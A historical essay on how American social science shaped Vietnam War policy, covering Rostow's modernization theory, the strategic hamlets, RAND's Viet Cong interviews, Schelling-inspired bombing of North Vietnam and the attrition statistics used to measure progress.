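While McNamara's analysts compared missiles, other advisers to the Kennedy administration tried to explain why peasants in poor countries joined communist rebellions. Many of them relied on modernization theory, which holds that all societies develop along much the same path, from village farming to modern industry, and that rich countries can help poor ones along it. The theory faced its hardest test in South Vietnam, where communist-led guerrillas, whom the Americans called the Viet Cong, were fighting the government of President Ngo Dinh Diem.

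### Rostow's stages

Walt Rostow set out the best-known version in lectures at Cambridge University in 1958 and published it two years later as *The Stages of Economic Growth*, with the subtitle *A Non-Communist Manifesto*. Marx had also described history as a series of stages, but his ended in communism and Rostow's ended in something like an American suburb. Rostow named five:

- In a traditional society most people farm, and limited technology puts a ceiling on what they can produce.
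- In the preconditions for take-off, trade, schooling and a national government grow, often after contact with a richer country.
- In the take-off, which lasts about two decades, investment rises from 5 percent of national income or less to more than 10 percent, and steady growth becomes normal.
- In the drive to maturity, modern technology spreads through the whole economy. A country matures about sixty years after its take-off begins.
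- In the age of high mass consumption, ordinary families buy cars and household appliances.

Rostow calculated the investment figures by assuming that $3.50 of new capital adds about $1 to yearly output. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, a country has to invest 3.5 percent of its income to keep income per person from falling. To raise income per person by 2 percent a year, it has to increase total output by 3 percent, which requires investing 10.5 percent of its income.

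The economist Simon Kuznets objected that historical statistics rarely showed investment doubling so suddenly. A stage is also much easier to recognize afterward, and nobody in 1961 could tell whether South Vietnam was approaching a take-off.

Rostow turned his account of economic history into advice on guerrilla war in a 1961 speech at Fort Bragg, where the Army trained its special forces. Blackburn, in *Guerilla Warfare*, a hostile essay in the *New Left Review*, quotes Rostow's claim that communism is "best understood as a disease of the transition to modernization". Rostow argued that when trade and cities start to change a poor country, landlords and village elders lose their authority before a national government can replace them. A disciplined party can take power in that gap, especially with help from across a border, but it loses its chance once growth is under way. A friendly government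 therefore needs protection and aid only for a limited number of years. Because he stressed help from across the border, Rostow also favored bombing North Vietnam.

Comparing rebels to a disease made it easy to ignore their reasons for rebelling. Diem had abolished elected village councils in 1956, and under his land reform many peasants had to pay rent again for land that the communists had given them during the war against the French. Economic growth would not necessarily remove these grievances against his government.

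### A plan from Malaya

The Strategic Hamlet Program was the best-known attempt to protect and develop the countryside at the same time. According to *Strategic Hamlet Program, 1961-63*, a section of the Pentagon Papers (the Pentagon's secret history of the war), the program's outline came from Robert Thompson, a British official who had helped defeat a communist insurgency in Malaya. He gave Diem a plan for the Mekong Delta in November 1961.

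Thompson wanted to win loyalties rather than kill insurgents. The army would clear an area and hold it instead of sweeping through and leaving. Police and local militia would then protect the villagers while the government brought economic and social improvements. In fairly safe areas, people would live in lightly guarded "strategic hamlets" (a hamlet is the smallest rural community in South Vietnam, and three to five usually make up a village). In dangerous areas, especially near the Cambodian border, the government would move more people into heavily defended settlements. Thompson planned to start in populous areas with few guerrillas and expand slowly. Roger Hilsman, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, restated most of this for Kennedy in February 1962.

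Malaya was a doubtful model. Most of the guerrillas there came from an ethnic Chinese minority, and many of the people the British moved were squatters without title to their land, whereas South Vietnamese peasants were leaving family fields and the graves of their ancestors. Earlier resettlement schemes in Vietnam had failed. The French had tried it, and in 1959 Diem started gathering 300 to 500 families at a time into "agrovilles", but he slowed the program within a year because peasants complained.

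The plan won wide agreement partly because its supporters wanted different things from it. American military advisers wanted the South Vietnamese army to hunt guerrillas and worried that guarding villages would tie it down. American civilians cared most about the later steps, meant to make the government popular. Diem wanted American money without American control, and a firmer grip on the countryside. Because guards and fences both protect villagers from guerrillas and let a government watch them, nobody could tell from a finished hamlet whose purpose it served.

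### Moving the villagers

The first hamlets with American backing went up in Binh Duong, a province north of Saigon where the government controlled 10 of 46 villages. Starting there was nearly the opposite of what Thompson had advised. The Americans accepted the choice because Diem preferred it and they had long wanted him to take the initiative.

Operation Sunrise began on March 22, 1962. Soldiers moved in and the guerrillas disappeared into the jungle. Officials persuaded 70 families to move and forced another 135 from their homes. The old houses burned, along with many of the families' possessions. The United States had provided $300,000 in local currency for the operation, but the South Vietnamese government held most of it back until it was sure the families would stay. The more than 200 families included only 120 men of fighting age, which suggests many other men had already joined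 the Viet Cong.

Resettlement sometimes went better. Near Ca Mau, in the far south, a regimental commander moved 11,000 people, some of them under duress, into nine hamlets in an area that the Viet Cong had almost entirely controlled. When McNamara visited in May, none of the nine had come under attack, and the villagers were pleased to have escaped Viet Cong taxes.

RAND sent the political scientist John Donnell and the anthropologist Gerald Hickey to study the early hamlets. In *The Vietnamese Strategic Hamlets* (1962), they examined the hamlets' effects on village life, not their military value. They warned that peasants resented digging ditches and building fences without pay, often when they needed to be in their fields, and that the program would not win support unless it made people better off. By Hickey's later account, officials in Saigon and Washington took this badly, and Victor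 Krulak, the Marine general who oversaw counterinsurgency for the Joint Chiefs, pounded his desk and said the Americans would make the peasants do what was necessary.

A more intelligent adviser would have made little difference, because RAND's researchers had identified a central problem within months. Following their advice would have required Diem's government to pay for labor it was getting for free, and the Americans to slow a program they were pleased to see moving.

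### Counting hamlets

The government reported 1,300 finished hamlets in April 1962. By the end of September it claimed 3,225 of a planned 11,316, with 4.3 million people in them, a third of the population. In December it claimed 39 percent, a figure that American officials doubted, according to the History Channel's *This Day In History*.

Despite such doubts, American reports concentrated on numbers such as the rate of construction, the number of Viet Cong attacks and the share of the rural population under government control, which rose from 47 percent in July 1962 to 54 percent the following April. The Pentagon agreed to pay $13 million for 1,500 kits of barbed wire, weapons and radios. Finished hamlets had become a proxy for the loyalty of the people inside them. The Pentagon's historians thought the hamlet program was especially prone to this mistake. Each step depended on the one before,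 and failure in one could undo success in another, so it was very hard to know how well the program was doing before it ended.

Even an accurate number could support opposite conclusions. The Joint Chiefs noted that the Viet Cong had overrun fewer than 0.2 percent of the hamlets and inferred that villagers must be finding some tranquility there. Thompson later argued that the lack of attacks was a sign that the Viet Cong had infiltrated the hamlets and did not need to attack them.

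The program had competent supporters on the ground. In *Vietnam Journal*, an evaluation he wrote in May as head of the American rural aid office, Phillips (1963) reported "highly significant progress" in many provinces. In the pages the CIA later released, he also warned that many relocations in the Delta were meant mainly to secure roads and could cause the program to fail. He thought Long An, a province just south of Saigon, was generally doing well.

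On November 1, 1963, a group of generals overthrew Diem, and he and his brother Ngo Dinh Nhu, who ran the hamlet program, were killed. McNamara's files from his visit that December contain an unsigned paper, which the State Department published as *Report on the Situation in Long An Province*. A note by Ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge on the published copy describes its author as "an intelligent American". Officials had reported 219 finished hamlets in Long An, but the author found that at most 35 could keep the Viet Cong out and give people security and a chance to prosper. Nine of those were really parts of towns, which leaves at most 26 working hamlets out of 210 in the countryside, or about one in eight.

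Some of the missing hamlets may have worked before the coup. The Viet Cong attacked many while the government was in confusion, and residents who wanted to go home left. The count therefore cannot show how much officials had exaggerated earlier, but it suggests that most of the hamlets had little loyalty or defense, since they lasted only a few weeks without Diem. The generals halted the program in early December and tried to revive it the next year under a new name.

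Americans usually explained the program's failure by saying that Nhu had built too many hamlets too fast in places the army could not protect. One of the program's overseers, Colonel Pham Ngoc Thao, was a secret communist agent who pushed for speed, though Nhu needed little encouragement. The Pentagon Papers found these explanations incomplete and judged that the program had probably been flawed from the start because it alienated many of the people it was meant to win over. Their verdict on the wider doctrine of counterinsurgency was only "case not proved", since a slow, well-run program might have succeeded or might have angered people more slowly. That is a fair conclusion from one failure, but the doctrine was hard to refute because its supporters could always blame poor management.

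### Interviewing the Viet Cong

In 1964 the Pentagon asked RAND to find out who the Viet Cong were and why they kept fighting. Joseph Zasloff, a political scientist, led the Viet Cong Motivation and Morale Project with Donnell. RAND's *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale in 1964* drew on interviews that a team of Americans and Vietnamese conducted with 145 prisoners, defectors and suspects between July and December.

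Zasloff and Donnell described a disciplined and committed enemy. Many fighters had joined because of landlords, corrupt officials or the lack of any way to get ahead, and they saw the war as a continuation of the fight for independence from France. This was a problem for Rostow's theory, because the Viet Cong seemed to be offering young peasants some of the opportunities that modernization was supposed to bring. By one account, John McNaughton, one of McNamara's closest aides, responded to their briefing by saying that if it was right, the United States was fighting on the side that was going to lose.

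Leon Gouré, a Moscow-born specialist on Soviet civil defense, then took over the project and shifted its main question from why the Viet Cong fought to how air and artillery attacks were affecting them. In a report of August 1965 and many briefings, he argued that the attacks were wearing the fighters down and that fewer of them expected to win. He also found that villagers often blamed the Viet Cong for drawing fire on their homes. *Some findings of the Viet Cong motivation and morale study* (Gouré, Russo and Scott, 1966) extended the work with interviews from the second half of 1965. Senior officials welcomed his conclusions and heard from him often. His work encouraged the bombing, which had already begun.

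His evidence had a serious weakness, because he could interview only people who had been captured or had defected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of captured fighters and 80 percent of defectors doubt that their side will win. If a quarter of the people interviewed are defectors, 42.5 percent of the sample will have doubts. If three-quarters are defectors, the figure is 67.5 percent, even though morale among those still fighting hasn't changed. Prisoners in South Vietnamese jails also had good reason to tell an American's interviewer what he seemed to want to hear.

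RAND brought in Konrad Kellen, a German-born analyst who had studied the morale of German soldiers in the Second World War. *Saigon, 1965*, by the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, includes a recording in which Kellen calls Gouré "extremely partisan". Gladwell also describes how Kellen and Gouré read an interview with a captured Viet Cong captain. Asked whether his side could win, the captain said no, which sounded like poor morale. Later he was asked whether the Americans could win, and he said no again. Kellen concluded that the captain was not thinking about winning and losing at all, and that such an enemy would be very hard to discourage.

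Kellen's reading has held up much better than Gouré's. Bombing did frighten people, and defections rose sharply in 1965, so the distress Gouré reported was real. But he used the feelings of individual fighters to make a prediction about the whole movement, and in early 1968 the Viet Cong could still attack most of the cities in South Vietnam. RAND published work on both sides. *User's Guide to the Rand Interviews in Vietnam* (Davison, 1972) lists Kellen's profile of North Vietnamese soldiers in the same series as Gouré's reports. By the end of 1968 the project had produced about 2,400 interviews, and officials who preferred Gouré's conclusions could still cite them.

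### Rebellion as a supply system

Other RAND analysts thought the whole argument about loyalty was a mistake. In *Insurgency and Counterinsurgency* (1965), the economist Charles Wolf challenged the doctrine that popular support is the key to winning. He developed an alternative with Nathan Leites, a political scientist known for his work on Soviet leaders.

In *Rebellion and Authority*, Leites and Wolf (1970) assumed that villagers weigh what they stand to gain and lose and then choose a side. A peasant may dislike the rebels and still feed them because they will punish him if he refuses. They described rebellion as a system that turns recruits, food, information and weapons into attacks. A government can make these supplies scarcer or more expensive, disrupt the organization that uses them, destroy the rebel forces, or protect itself better against their attacks. Trying to become more popular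 might achieve very little.

The theory had an unwelcome implication, that rural aid could increase the rebels' supplies. Suppose a family grows 100 baskets of rice, eats 80 and gives the rebels half of the remaining 20. If aid raises the harvest to 120 baskets and the family still eats 80, 40 are left over. The rebels' supply doubles to 20 baskets if the family keeps giving half, and it falls below the original 10 only if the family gives less than a quarter.

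This theory also led to harsh advice. Wolf wrote that soldiers might confiscate chickens or raze houses, provided that they did so to penalize people who had helped the insurgents. That condition matters because if soldiers punish everyone, a peasant gains nothing by refusing to help the rebels and may be safer joining them. To punish only those who helped, a government needs to know who they are, and it learns that mainly from villagers who are willing to talk. So the theory still requires some of the popular support it was supposed to make unnecessary. The rebels can also answer a threat with a worse one, a problem that a 2006 RAND review discusses as "ratcheted escalation."

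The theory had influential readers within RAND. Wohlstetter's *Comments on the Wolf-Leites Manuscript* (1968) mostly agreed with it, and Daniel Ellsberg also circulated comments. Later historical research has given the theory some support. *Bullets Not Ballots* (Hazelton 2021) studies five campaigns often cited as victories for good government, including the one in Malaya, and argues that the winning governments succeeded by using force against civilians and buying off rival elites. If Hazelton is right, Thompson's admirers misunderstood why his model worked. But her cases are victories, so they are weak evidence of how often the same brutality fails. American and South Vietnamese forces used a great deal of force against civilians and still lost.

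### How much the theory mattered

Historians disagree about whether modernization theory drove American policy. Michael Latham, in *Modernization as Ideology* (2000), treats the strategic hamlets as one of the theory's main products. He argues that officials' belief that they could engineer a new kind of citizen kept them from seeing how the hamlets resembled colonial resettlement. Nils Gilman, in *Mandarins of the Future* (2003), follows the theory from the universities into government and thinks it supplied the picture of a good society that American officials tried to export. Jacobin's *Walt Rostow's Development Theory Shows That Capitalism Relies on Brutal Violence* (2023) goes furthest, arguing that Rostow's support for violence in Vietnam followed directly from his theory.

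Bruce Kuklick argues in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that policymakers mostly used experts' ideas to justify what they had already decided to do. The history of the strategic hamlets partly supports him. Resettlement in Vietnam began before Rostow's book appeared, Thompson took his plan from Malaya, and Diem and Nhu had their own philosophy of self-reliant villages, which they called personalism. People who believed in development also disagreed about the war. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, then Kennedy's ambassador to India, warned that Diem would never reform because he would lose power if he did.

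So the theory seems unlikely to have produced the program. It probably had more effect on which questions officials failed to ask. Americans argued constantly about where to build hamlets, how fast, and whether peasants were getting their money, but they rarely asked whether safety and services would make people loyal to Diem's government. The Pentagon's historians compared the assumption that they would to the economists' idea that development leads to stability. According to American Foreign Relations' *Development Doctrine and Modernization Theory*, Henry Kissinger later said that the belief in an "automatic stabilizing factor" in economic development had proved clearly wrong. Rostow did not change his mind. He argued for the rest of his life that the war had given other Southeast Asian countries time to grow. Several did grow quickly, though they might have done so anyway.

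## Bombing North Vietnam as a bargaining move, 1964 to 1968

Rostow thought that protecting villages would not end the war in South Vietnam while North Vietnam kept sending men and weapons, so he also wanted to punish the North. By early 1964 he was head of the State Department's policy planning staff, and other officials came to call his idea the Rostow thesis. He argued that limited attacks, stepped up gradually and combined with political and economic pressure, could persuade a government to stop supplying a rebellion in another country. By this reasoning, the bombing only had to convince North Vietnam's leaders that sending help was not worth the damage, even if they were still able to send it.

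Bombing could work as a bargaining move only if North Vietnam's leaders had something to lose. Rostow told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the North's leader, Ho Chi Minh, had factories to protect and was no longer a guerrilla fighter with nothing at stake. North Vietnam had a new steelworks and several power plants, but industry produced only about 12 percent of national output, and most of the heavier weapons the North sent south came from the Soviet Union and China. In Rostow's own theory of history, societies progressed toward industry, which may have made it easy for him to think that Ho valued factories as much as he did.

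### From a thesis to a plan

At first, few of President Johnson's advisers wanted to bomb North Vietnam as a bargaining move. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2a*, which covers the planning of 1964, they came to see that only fairly heavy attacks were likely to compel the North. By June only the Joint Chiefs, Ambassador Lodge and Rostow were still pressing for more military action. In August, after a clash between American ships and North Vietnamese torpedo boats in the Gulf of Tonkin, Johnson ordered a retaliatory air strike and Congress authorized him to use force.

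Officials who reviewed the Rostow thesis that month thought it could work only if North Vietnam believed that the United States had limited aims but was totally committed to them, as it had been over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also thought the American public and foreign governments would have to support the bombing to the end, but they expected strong opposition from both.

John McNaughton, McNamara's aide, did much to turn the thesis into a plan. In October William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for the region, wrote a 42-page paper after talking with McNaughton, according to the State Department. It set out five options, including "systematic military pressures" against the North. By late November the officials had narrowed the options to three. The United States could carry on as before with occasional reprisals, bomb hard and fast until the North gave in, or bomb gradually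 while offering to talk. McNaughton called the last of these "progressive squeeze-and-talk".

The government chose something close to the gradual option. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 3*, the volume on the start of the bombing, lists three aims for it: to show the North that the United States was determined, to raise morale in Saigon, and to inflict losses on the North. Planners hoped the bombing would give the Americans and South Vietnamese enough bargaining power to negotiate something better than a surrender. *I Made Mistakes*, a history of McNamara's Vietnam policy, recounts that he first resisted a larger commitment and then backed bombing as a substitute for ground troops. Six days after the sustained bombing began, Marines landed to guard the air base at Da Nang.

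McNaughton did not expect much from his own plan. In a March 1965 memo he weighted American aims in South Vietnam as 70 percent to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20 percent to keep the territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent to give its people a better and freer life. He also wrote that even if the patient died, the United States should come out looking like a "good doctor", having taken risks and hurt the enemy badly.

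### What Schelling told McNaughton

Schelling turned down a Pentagon job in the early 1960s and recommended McNaughton, a friend from their days administering the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for postwar Europe. In 1964 McNaughton went to him for advice about the bombing. The best-known account comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan, in a 1983 book and a 2005 article. According to Kaplan, McNaughton wanted to know what the United States could ask North Vietnam to stop doing, how Americans would find out whether it had stopped, and what would keep it from starting again after the bombing ended. They talked for more than an hour and found no plausible answer. Schelling was sure only that the campaign should last no more than a few weeks.

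The 2005 article, whose opening appears in History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, calls Schelling's role in forming the strategy "crucial". *Some Like it Cold* (Sent, 2006) goes further, describing the bombing as a campaign inspired by Schelling. But Sent takes the story of the meeting from Kaplan, so her paper is not independent evidence for it.

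Military Strategy Magazine's essay on Schelling is more cautious. It says that the extent of his involvement is unclear, that he later denied any direct influence on policy, and that Robert Dodge's 2006 biography vigorously disputes Kaplan's account. McNaughton died in a plane crash in 1967, so the details of their private conversation must have come from Schelling or from someone who heard about it secondhand.

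Schelling's friendship with McNaughton is well documented, and McNaughton used the language of bargaining throughout his papers. It is much less certain what they said at the meeting. Kaplan's account also weakens his larger claim. If the account is accurate, Schelling advised against a long campaign, and the government then ran one for 43 months. Rostow and the Joint Chiefs had been urging bombing for their own reasons. Schelling probably gave the planners a way to describe what they were doing, and he may have made it sound more controllable than it was.

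### The steps of the squeeze

The bombing was meant to make North Vietnam stop something it was already doing. Schelling called this kind of threat compellence, which is harder than deterrence, the other kind he described. Each step of the plan relied on an assumption about North Vietnam's leaders.

- American planes would hit a few targets of modest value. The leaders had to feel the loss and connect it with their support for the Viet Cong.
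- The planes would spare Hanoi, the capital, and the port of Haiphong. The leaders had to see this as deliberate restraint and not as a sign that Americans were afraid of China.
- The bombing would pause to let them respond. They had to know what response would satisfy the Americans, be able to give it without disgrace, and trust that the bombing would not resume anyway.
- If they did nothing, heavier attacks would follow. They had to fear losing what was still standing more than they feared losing the South.

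Schelling added in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the opponent needs a specific demand and enough time to meet it. The American demand was never very specific. During the first bombing pause, in May 1965, the North Vietnamese embassy in Moscow returned the American message explaining the pause.

The last assumption is the most important, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose North Vietnam's leaders value unifying the country at 100 and think they have a 60 percent chance of achieving it, so fighting on is worth 60 to them. Their factories are worth 80. A believable threat to destroy all the factories should then make them stop. But if the Americans bomb gradually, and first destroy 30 worth of factories to show they are serious, only 50 is left to threaten, and the leaders do better by fighting on. If they value unification at 500, fighting on is worth 300, and no attack on factories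 would be enough to stop them.

Military Strategy Magazine quotes Schelling's later complaint that the Americans had tried to show they could stand more pain than the Viet Cong, who "weren't rational". A simpler explanation, based on his own theory, is that the Vietnamese communists held out longer than the Americans because they had much more at stake.

### The warnings

Rostow ordered one of the studies that contradicted him. Robert Johnson, a member of his staff, led a committee from the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs, the CIA and the U.S. Information Agency that examined whether bombing would convince the North that continuing the war would do it too much harm. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reports the committee's conclusion that escalation would not intimidate the North or save the government in Saigon. At best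 it might bring a temporary respite. The South Vietnamese government might collapse during the bombing, and opposition might grow in the United States. Robert Johnson believed that Rostow had read the study and that the president probably had. Johnson admitted that his committee could not suggest any other strategy that would prevent a communist victory.

In a war game that formed part of this work, General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam, which responded to simulated bombing by sending more troops south. The game ended with the Americans still bombing and South Vietnam in worse shape. Wheeler became chairman of the Joint Chiefs in July 1964 and supported the actual bombing.

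The Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency, for which Schelling had also run games, explored the same question in a series called SIGMA from 1962 to 1967. The game Robert Johnson described was probably part of this series. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) records a game held from April 6 to 9 that year, with three teams of about 15 players and two rounds of moves. Umpires used their own judgment to decide what each move achieved.

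Schneider and Ganz (2024) found in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that the results hardly changed from game to game. The American team bombed, the North withstood the bombing, and the war dragged on. In 1962 the communist team explained that "our objective was to win even though it might take years", while the Americans seemed to be trying not to lose. A 1964 report concluded that the American strategy would need strong backing from Congress and the public.

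CIA director John McCone and Undersecretary of State George Ball both wrote that the games had made them doubt the case for bombing. Ball asked Rusk that year why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. Others dismissed the results. General Curtis LeMay, by then Air Force chief of staff, thought the games gave too little weight to airpower, and McNamara thought they gave too much to human emotions and too little to calculations of damage. William Bundy later said that officials had ignored the games because theorists ran them, according to *Theory Meets Practice*, a study of social science in the war. This excuse is weak because his brother McGeorge, Johnson's national security adviser, was one of the players. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results ever went beyond McNamara to the president.

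McNamara had a point, because an umpire who believed in bombing could have produced a different result. But damage calculations would not have shown how much damage North Vietnam's leaders would accept, and a player acting as one of them at least had to think about that.

The intelligence agencies gave separate warnings. *Time of Decision*, part of a 1969 history of the State Department's intelligence bureau, recounts that the agencies generally agreed that bombing would not make the North stop the war. Most thought the North might temporarily reduce its support for the war to gain a respite, but the State Department's bureau expected it to fight harder, perhaps sending its own army south.

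The bureau was right about the main question but wrong about some others. In January 1965 it still thought the North was unlikely to send regular units unless the United States bombed it, but the first units had already arrived, probably under a decision made the previous spring. So the bombing cannot have caused all of the escalation that followed. The bureau also expected heavy attacks to bring China's air force into the war. China instead sent antiaircraft and engineering troops, who stayed in the North.

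These warnings failed partly because officials kept changing the purpose of the bombing. According to *Time of Decision*, they first wanted to cut supply routes, then to persuade the North to stop, then to strengthen the government in Saigon. In February 1965, after an attack on an American base at Pleiku, McGeorge Bundy recommended "sustained reprisal". In excerpts published by the historian KC Johnson, Bundy accepts that this would mean significant American air losses. He put the chance of success somewhere between 25 and 75 percent, and argued that bombing would be worthwhile even if it failed, because nobody could then say the United States had not done all it could. This argument did not depend on whether bombing would work, which was the question Robert Johnson's committee had asked.

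### What the bombing achieved

The bombing campaign, called Rolling Thunder, began on March 2, 1965. In the first raid, 104 American and 19 South Vietnamese aircraft attacked a supply depot and a small naval base (Parks 1982). Over three years and eight months, the Air Force and Navy flew more than 350,000 combat sorties over the North, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Estimates range from about 640,000 to 860,000 tons of bombs dropped and from 30,000 to 182,000 North Vietnamese civilians killed.

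The Pentagon Papers include figures for the first two years, with damage as the CIA estimated it.

| | 1965 (ten months) | 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack sorties | 55,000 | 148,000 |
| Tons of bombs | 33,000 | 128,000 |
| American aircraft lost | 171 | 318 |
| Direct cost to the United States | $460 million | $1.2 billion |
| Estimated damage to North Vietnam | $70 million | $130 million |
| Cost per dollar of damage | $6.60 | $9.60 |

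Nearly four times the tonnage did less than twice the damage, as one would expect once the best targets were gone. The cost per dollar of damage is a poor criterion, although it became a favorite argument against the bombing. The damage in 1966 was about 8 percent of North Vietnam's yearly output of about $1.6 billion, while the bombing cost less than 0.2 percent of American output. If the aim was to hurt the North more than the United States, the bombing was doing that. But Soviet and Chinese aid was worth more than everything the bombs destroyed.

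Infiltration is better evidence that the campaign failed. By rough American estimates, about 35,000 North Vietnamese went south in 1965 and about 90,000 in 1967. The bombing may have slowed the increase, and it forced the North to put several hundred thousand people to work on repairs and air defense. But the communist forces in the South needed very little from outside, because they got most of their food and many of their supplies locally. Suppose the trails could carry 200 tons a day and the troops needed 40. Bombing would have to stop more than 80 percent of the traffic before they ran short.

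### The scientists' barrier

In the summer of 1966 McNamara received a review of the bombing from the JASON scientists, a group of mostly university physicists who advised the Pentagon. Forty-seven scientists worked on it, and George Kistiakowsky, who had criticized the nuclear war plan in 1960, helped lead them. They concluded that the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on the North's ability to support the war at its current level. North Vietnam was a poor target because it was mostly agricultural, with little industry and generous allies. The scientists also rejected the hope that bombing would weaken the leaders' will and saw no firm basis for saying that any feasible amount would succeed. That August the CIA reached a similar conclusion about communist will in a 250-page study, described in the National Security Archive's *A Retrospective Preface Thirty-five Years Later*.

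The scientists proposed an electronic barrier across the infiltration routes. Aircraft would scatter millions of small mines, along with tiny noise-making charges that would go off underfoot. Sensors would pick up the explosions, footsteps and trucks and radio them to patrol planes, which would call in strikes with cluster bombs. The barrier would cost about $800 million a year. The scientists warned that the North would look for countermeasures, so the barrier would need constant improvement.

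McNamara approved it in September. The part near the border between North and South, which included fortified posts, was never finished. The part in Laos operated until the early 1970s, but its results were as hard to judge as those of the bombing. In 1970 the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks there than the American embassy in Laos believed North Vietnam had. The scientists had assessed the bombing carefully but were much more hopeful about their own replacement for it, which faced the same problem of small loads and many routes.

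The study helped change McNamara's mind, and in October 1966 he advised Johnson to stop increasing the bombing. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b* describes a continuing dispute over the first seven months of 1967, in which McNamara and McNaughton led the attempt to reduce the bombing while the military mostly wanted a much larger campaign. Johnson limited the bombing in March 1968 and ended it that autumn.

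### Whether it was too gradual

Many airmen blamed the way civilians ran the campaign. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder*, gradual escalation gave the North time to recover and adjust. Pilots could not attack a surface-to-air missile site unless it fired at them, and for two years could not bomb enemy fighter bases. The Joint Chiefs had wanted to hit 94 targets in a short, heavy campaign. The military historian Mark Clodfelter agrees in *Air Power and Limited War* that Johnson's political controls limited what the bombing could do. Even Rostow later called the campaign "a very clumsy operation" in an interview published by the National Security Archive.

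The complaint is at least partly fair. North Vietnam's air defenses were weak in early 1965 and formidable two years later, and Americans died because of the restrictions. But Johnson imposed them to avoid another war with China, which had entered the Korean War in 1950 when American troops approached its border.

It is harder to show that a heavier campaign would have made the North give up. The United States tried one version in the summer of 1966, when it attacked the North's oil storage, which the Joint Chiefs had long called a critical target. Within about a month, American planes had destroyed some 70 percent of the large storage sites, but the North had already spread much of its fuel around the country in drums and small tanks, and its trucks kept moving. By the end of 1967, American planes had hit most of the 94 targets. The political scientist Robert Pape has called it a myth that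 civilian restrictions ruined the campaign.

A sudden attack in 1965 might still have shocked North Vietnam's leaders in a way that the same bombs spread over three years did not. Defenders of airpower often cite 1972, when President Nixon bombed the North far more freely and a peace agreement followed in January 1973. But by then the North was fighting with tanks and heavy artillery, which needed much more fuel and ammunition than guerrillas did. Nixon was also asking for less, and the agreement let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South. They captured Saigon in 1975.

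## Measuring the war in South Vietnam, 1965 to 1973

While American planes bombed North Vietnam, American soldiers in the South were trying to kill enemy troops faster than the enemy could replace them. McNamara called the war "one of attrition" in *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965* and warned that it might test endurance in the United States as much as in Vietnam. The war had no front line, so a map could not show who was winning. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in South Vietnam, relied heavily on the number of enemy dead as evidence of progress.

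### The crossover point

Westmoreland aimed to reach the "crossover point", at which the enemy would lose more men than it could replace. Heavy enemy losses alone would not achieve this, because an army that loses 3,000 men a week and gains 3,100 is still growing.

In March 1967 Westmoreland asked for more troops. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b* reproduces the calculations that Alain Enthoven's Systems Analysis office made in response. Westmoreland's command and the intelligence agencies agreed that the enemy could replace 3,265 men a week, or about 170,000 a year, indefinitely. The analysts projected weekly enemy losses for three sizes of American force, first at the high rate of early 1967 and then at the average rate of 1966.

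| American force | Enemy losses at early 1967 rate | Enemy losses at 1966 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Already approved (about 480,000) | 3,188 | 2,121 |
| Westmoreland's minimum request (about 560,000) | 3,404 | 2,265 |
| Westmoreland's preferred request (about 676,000) | 3,696 | 2,460 |

At the 1966 rate, none of the three forces comes near 3,265 a week. At the higher rate, the minimum request exceeds that figure by 139 men a week and the preferred request by 431. The analysts calculated that even at 431 a week, the United States would need over ten years to eliminate the enemy. The command estimated enemy strength at the time at just under 300,000, which gives about 13 years with the preferred force and about 40 with the minimum one.

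In April 1967 Westmoreland told President Johnson that in most of the country his forces had reached the crossover point, where the enemy loses men faster than it can replace them. Johnson asked whether the enemy couldn't add divisions too, and where it would all end. Other official figures already showed that the enemy had lost nearly 25,000 men in the first twelve weeks of the year, while nearly 4,000 more than that had come down from the North. Johnson later approved a ceiling of 525,000 troops, below both of Westmoreland's requests.

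### Who started the fights

The projections assumed that more American troops would mean more enemy dead. Enthoven's analysts doubted even this, because they thought the enemy decided how often to fight. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprinted the study behind their view. That study classified 56 fights from 1966, each involving at least a platoon, by how they began.

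| How the fight began | Fights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacked troops as they landed | 7 | 12.5% |
| Enemy attacked an American defensive position | 17 | 30% |
| Enemy ambushed or surrounded a moving American unit | 13 | 23% |
| Americans were surprised by a dug-in enemy | 7 | 12.5% |
| Americans attacked a dug-in enemy they had located | 3 | 5% |
| Americans ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 | 9% |
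| Both sides were surprised | 4 | 7% |

The enemy had the advantage of surprise in the first four groups, which make up 79 percent of the fights. The sample is small and comes from detailed accounts by two writers, who may have preferred dramatic battles. But an Army study of different battles found that the enemy started 88 percent of them.

As a broader check, the analysts also read the official reports on 77 American operations to find how each enemy soldier had died or been captured. The reports were so vague that the analysts could classify only 38 percent of 9,458 casualties. Of the classified casualties not caused by artillery, air strikes or mines, 62 percent had occurred in fights the enemy sought. This is much weaker support for the claim than the percentage suggests, because those 1,982 casualties were only about a fifth of the total.

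In 1968 the office compared monthly figures from January 1966 to the middle of 1968. Enemy deaths rose and fell closely with the number of enemy attacks (a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match) but had almost no relation to the number of large American and allied operations (0.07). American deaths tracked enemy attacks slightly more closely, at 0.93.

The Army staff objected that the comparison was unfair. An enemy attack is a fight by definition, but a large operation might involve a dozen fights or none. This is a good objection, and a fairer measure, the number of days battalions spent on operations, correlated moderately with enemy deaths. The analysts replied that in a long guerrilla war the ability to control casualties was part of the enemy's strategy.

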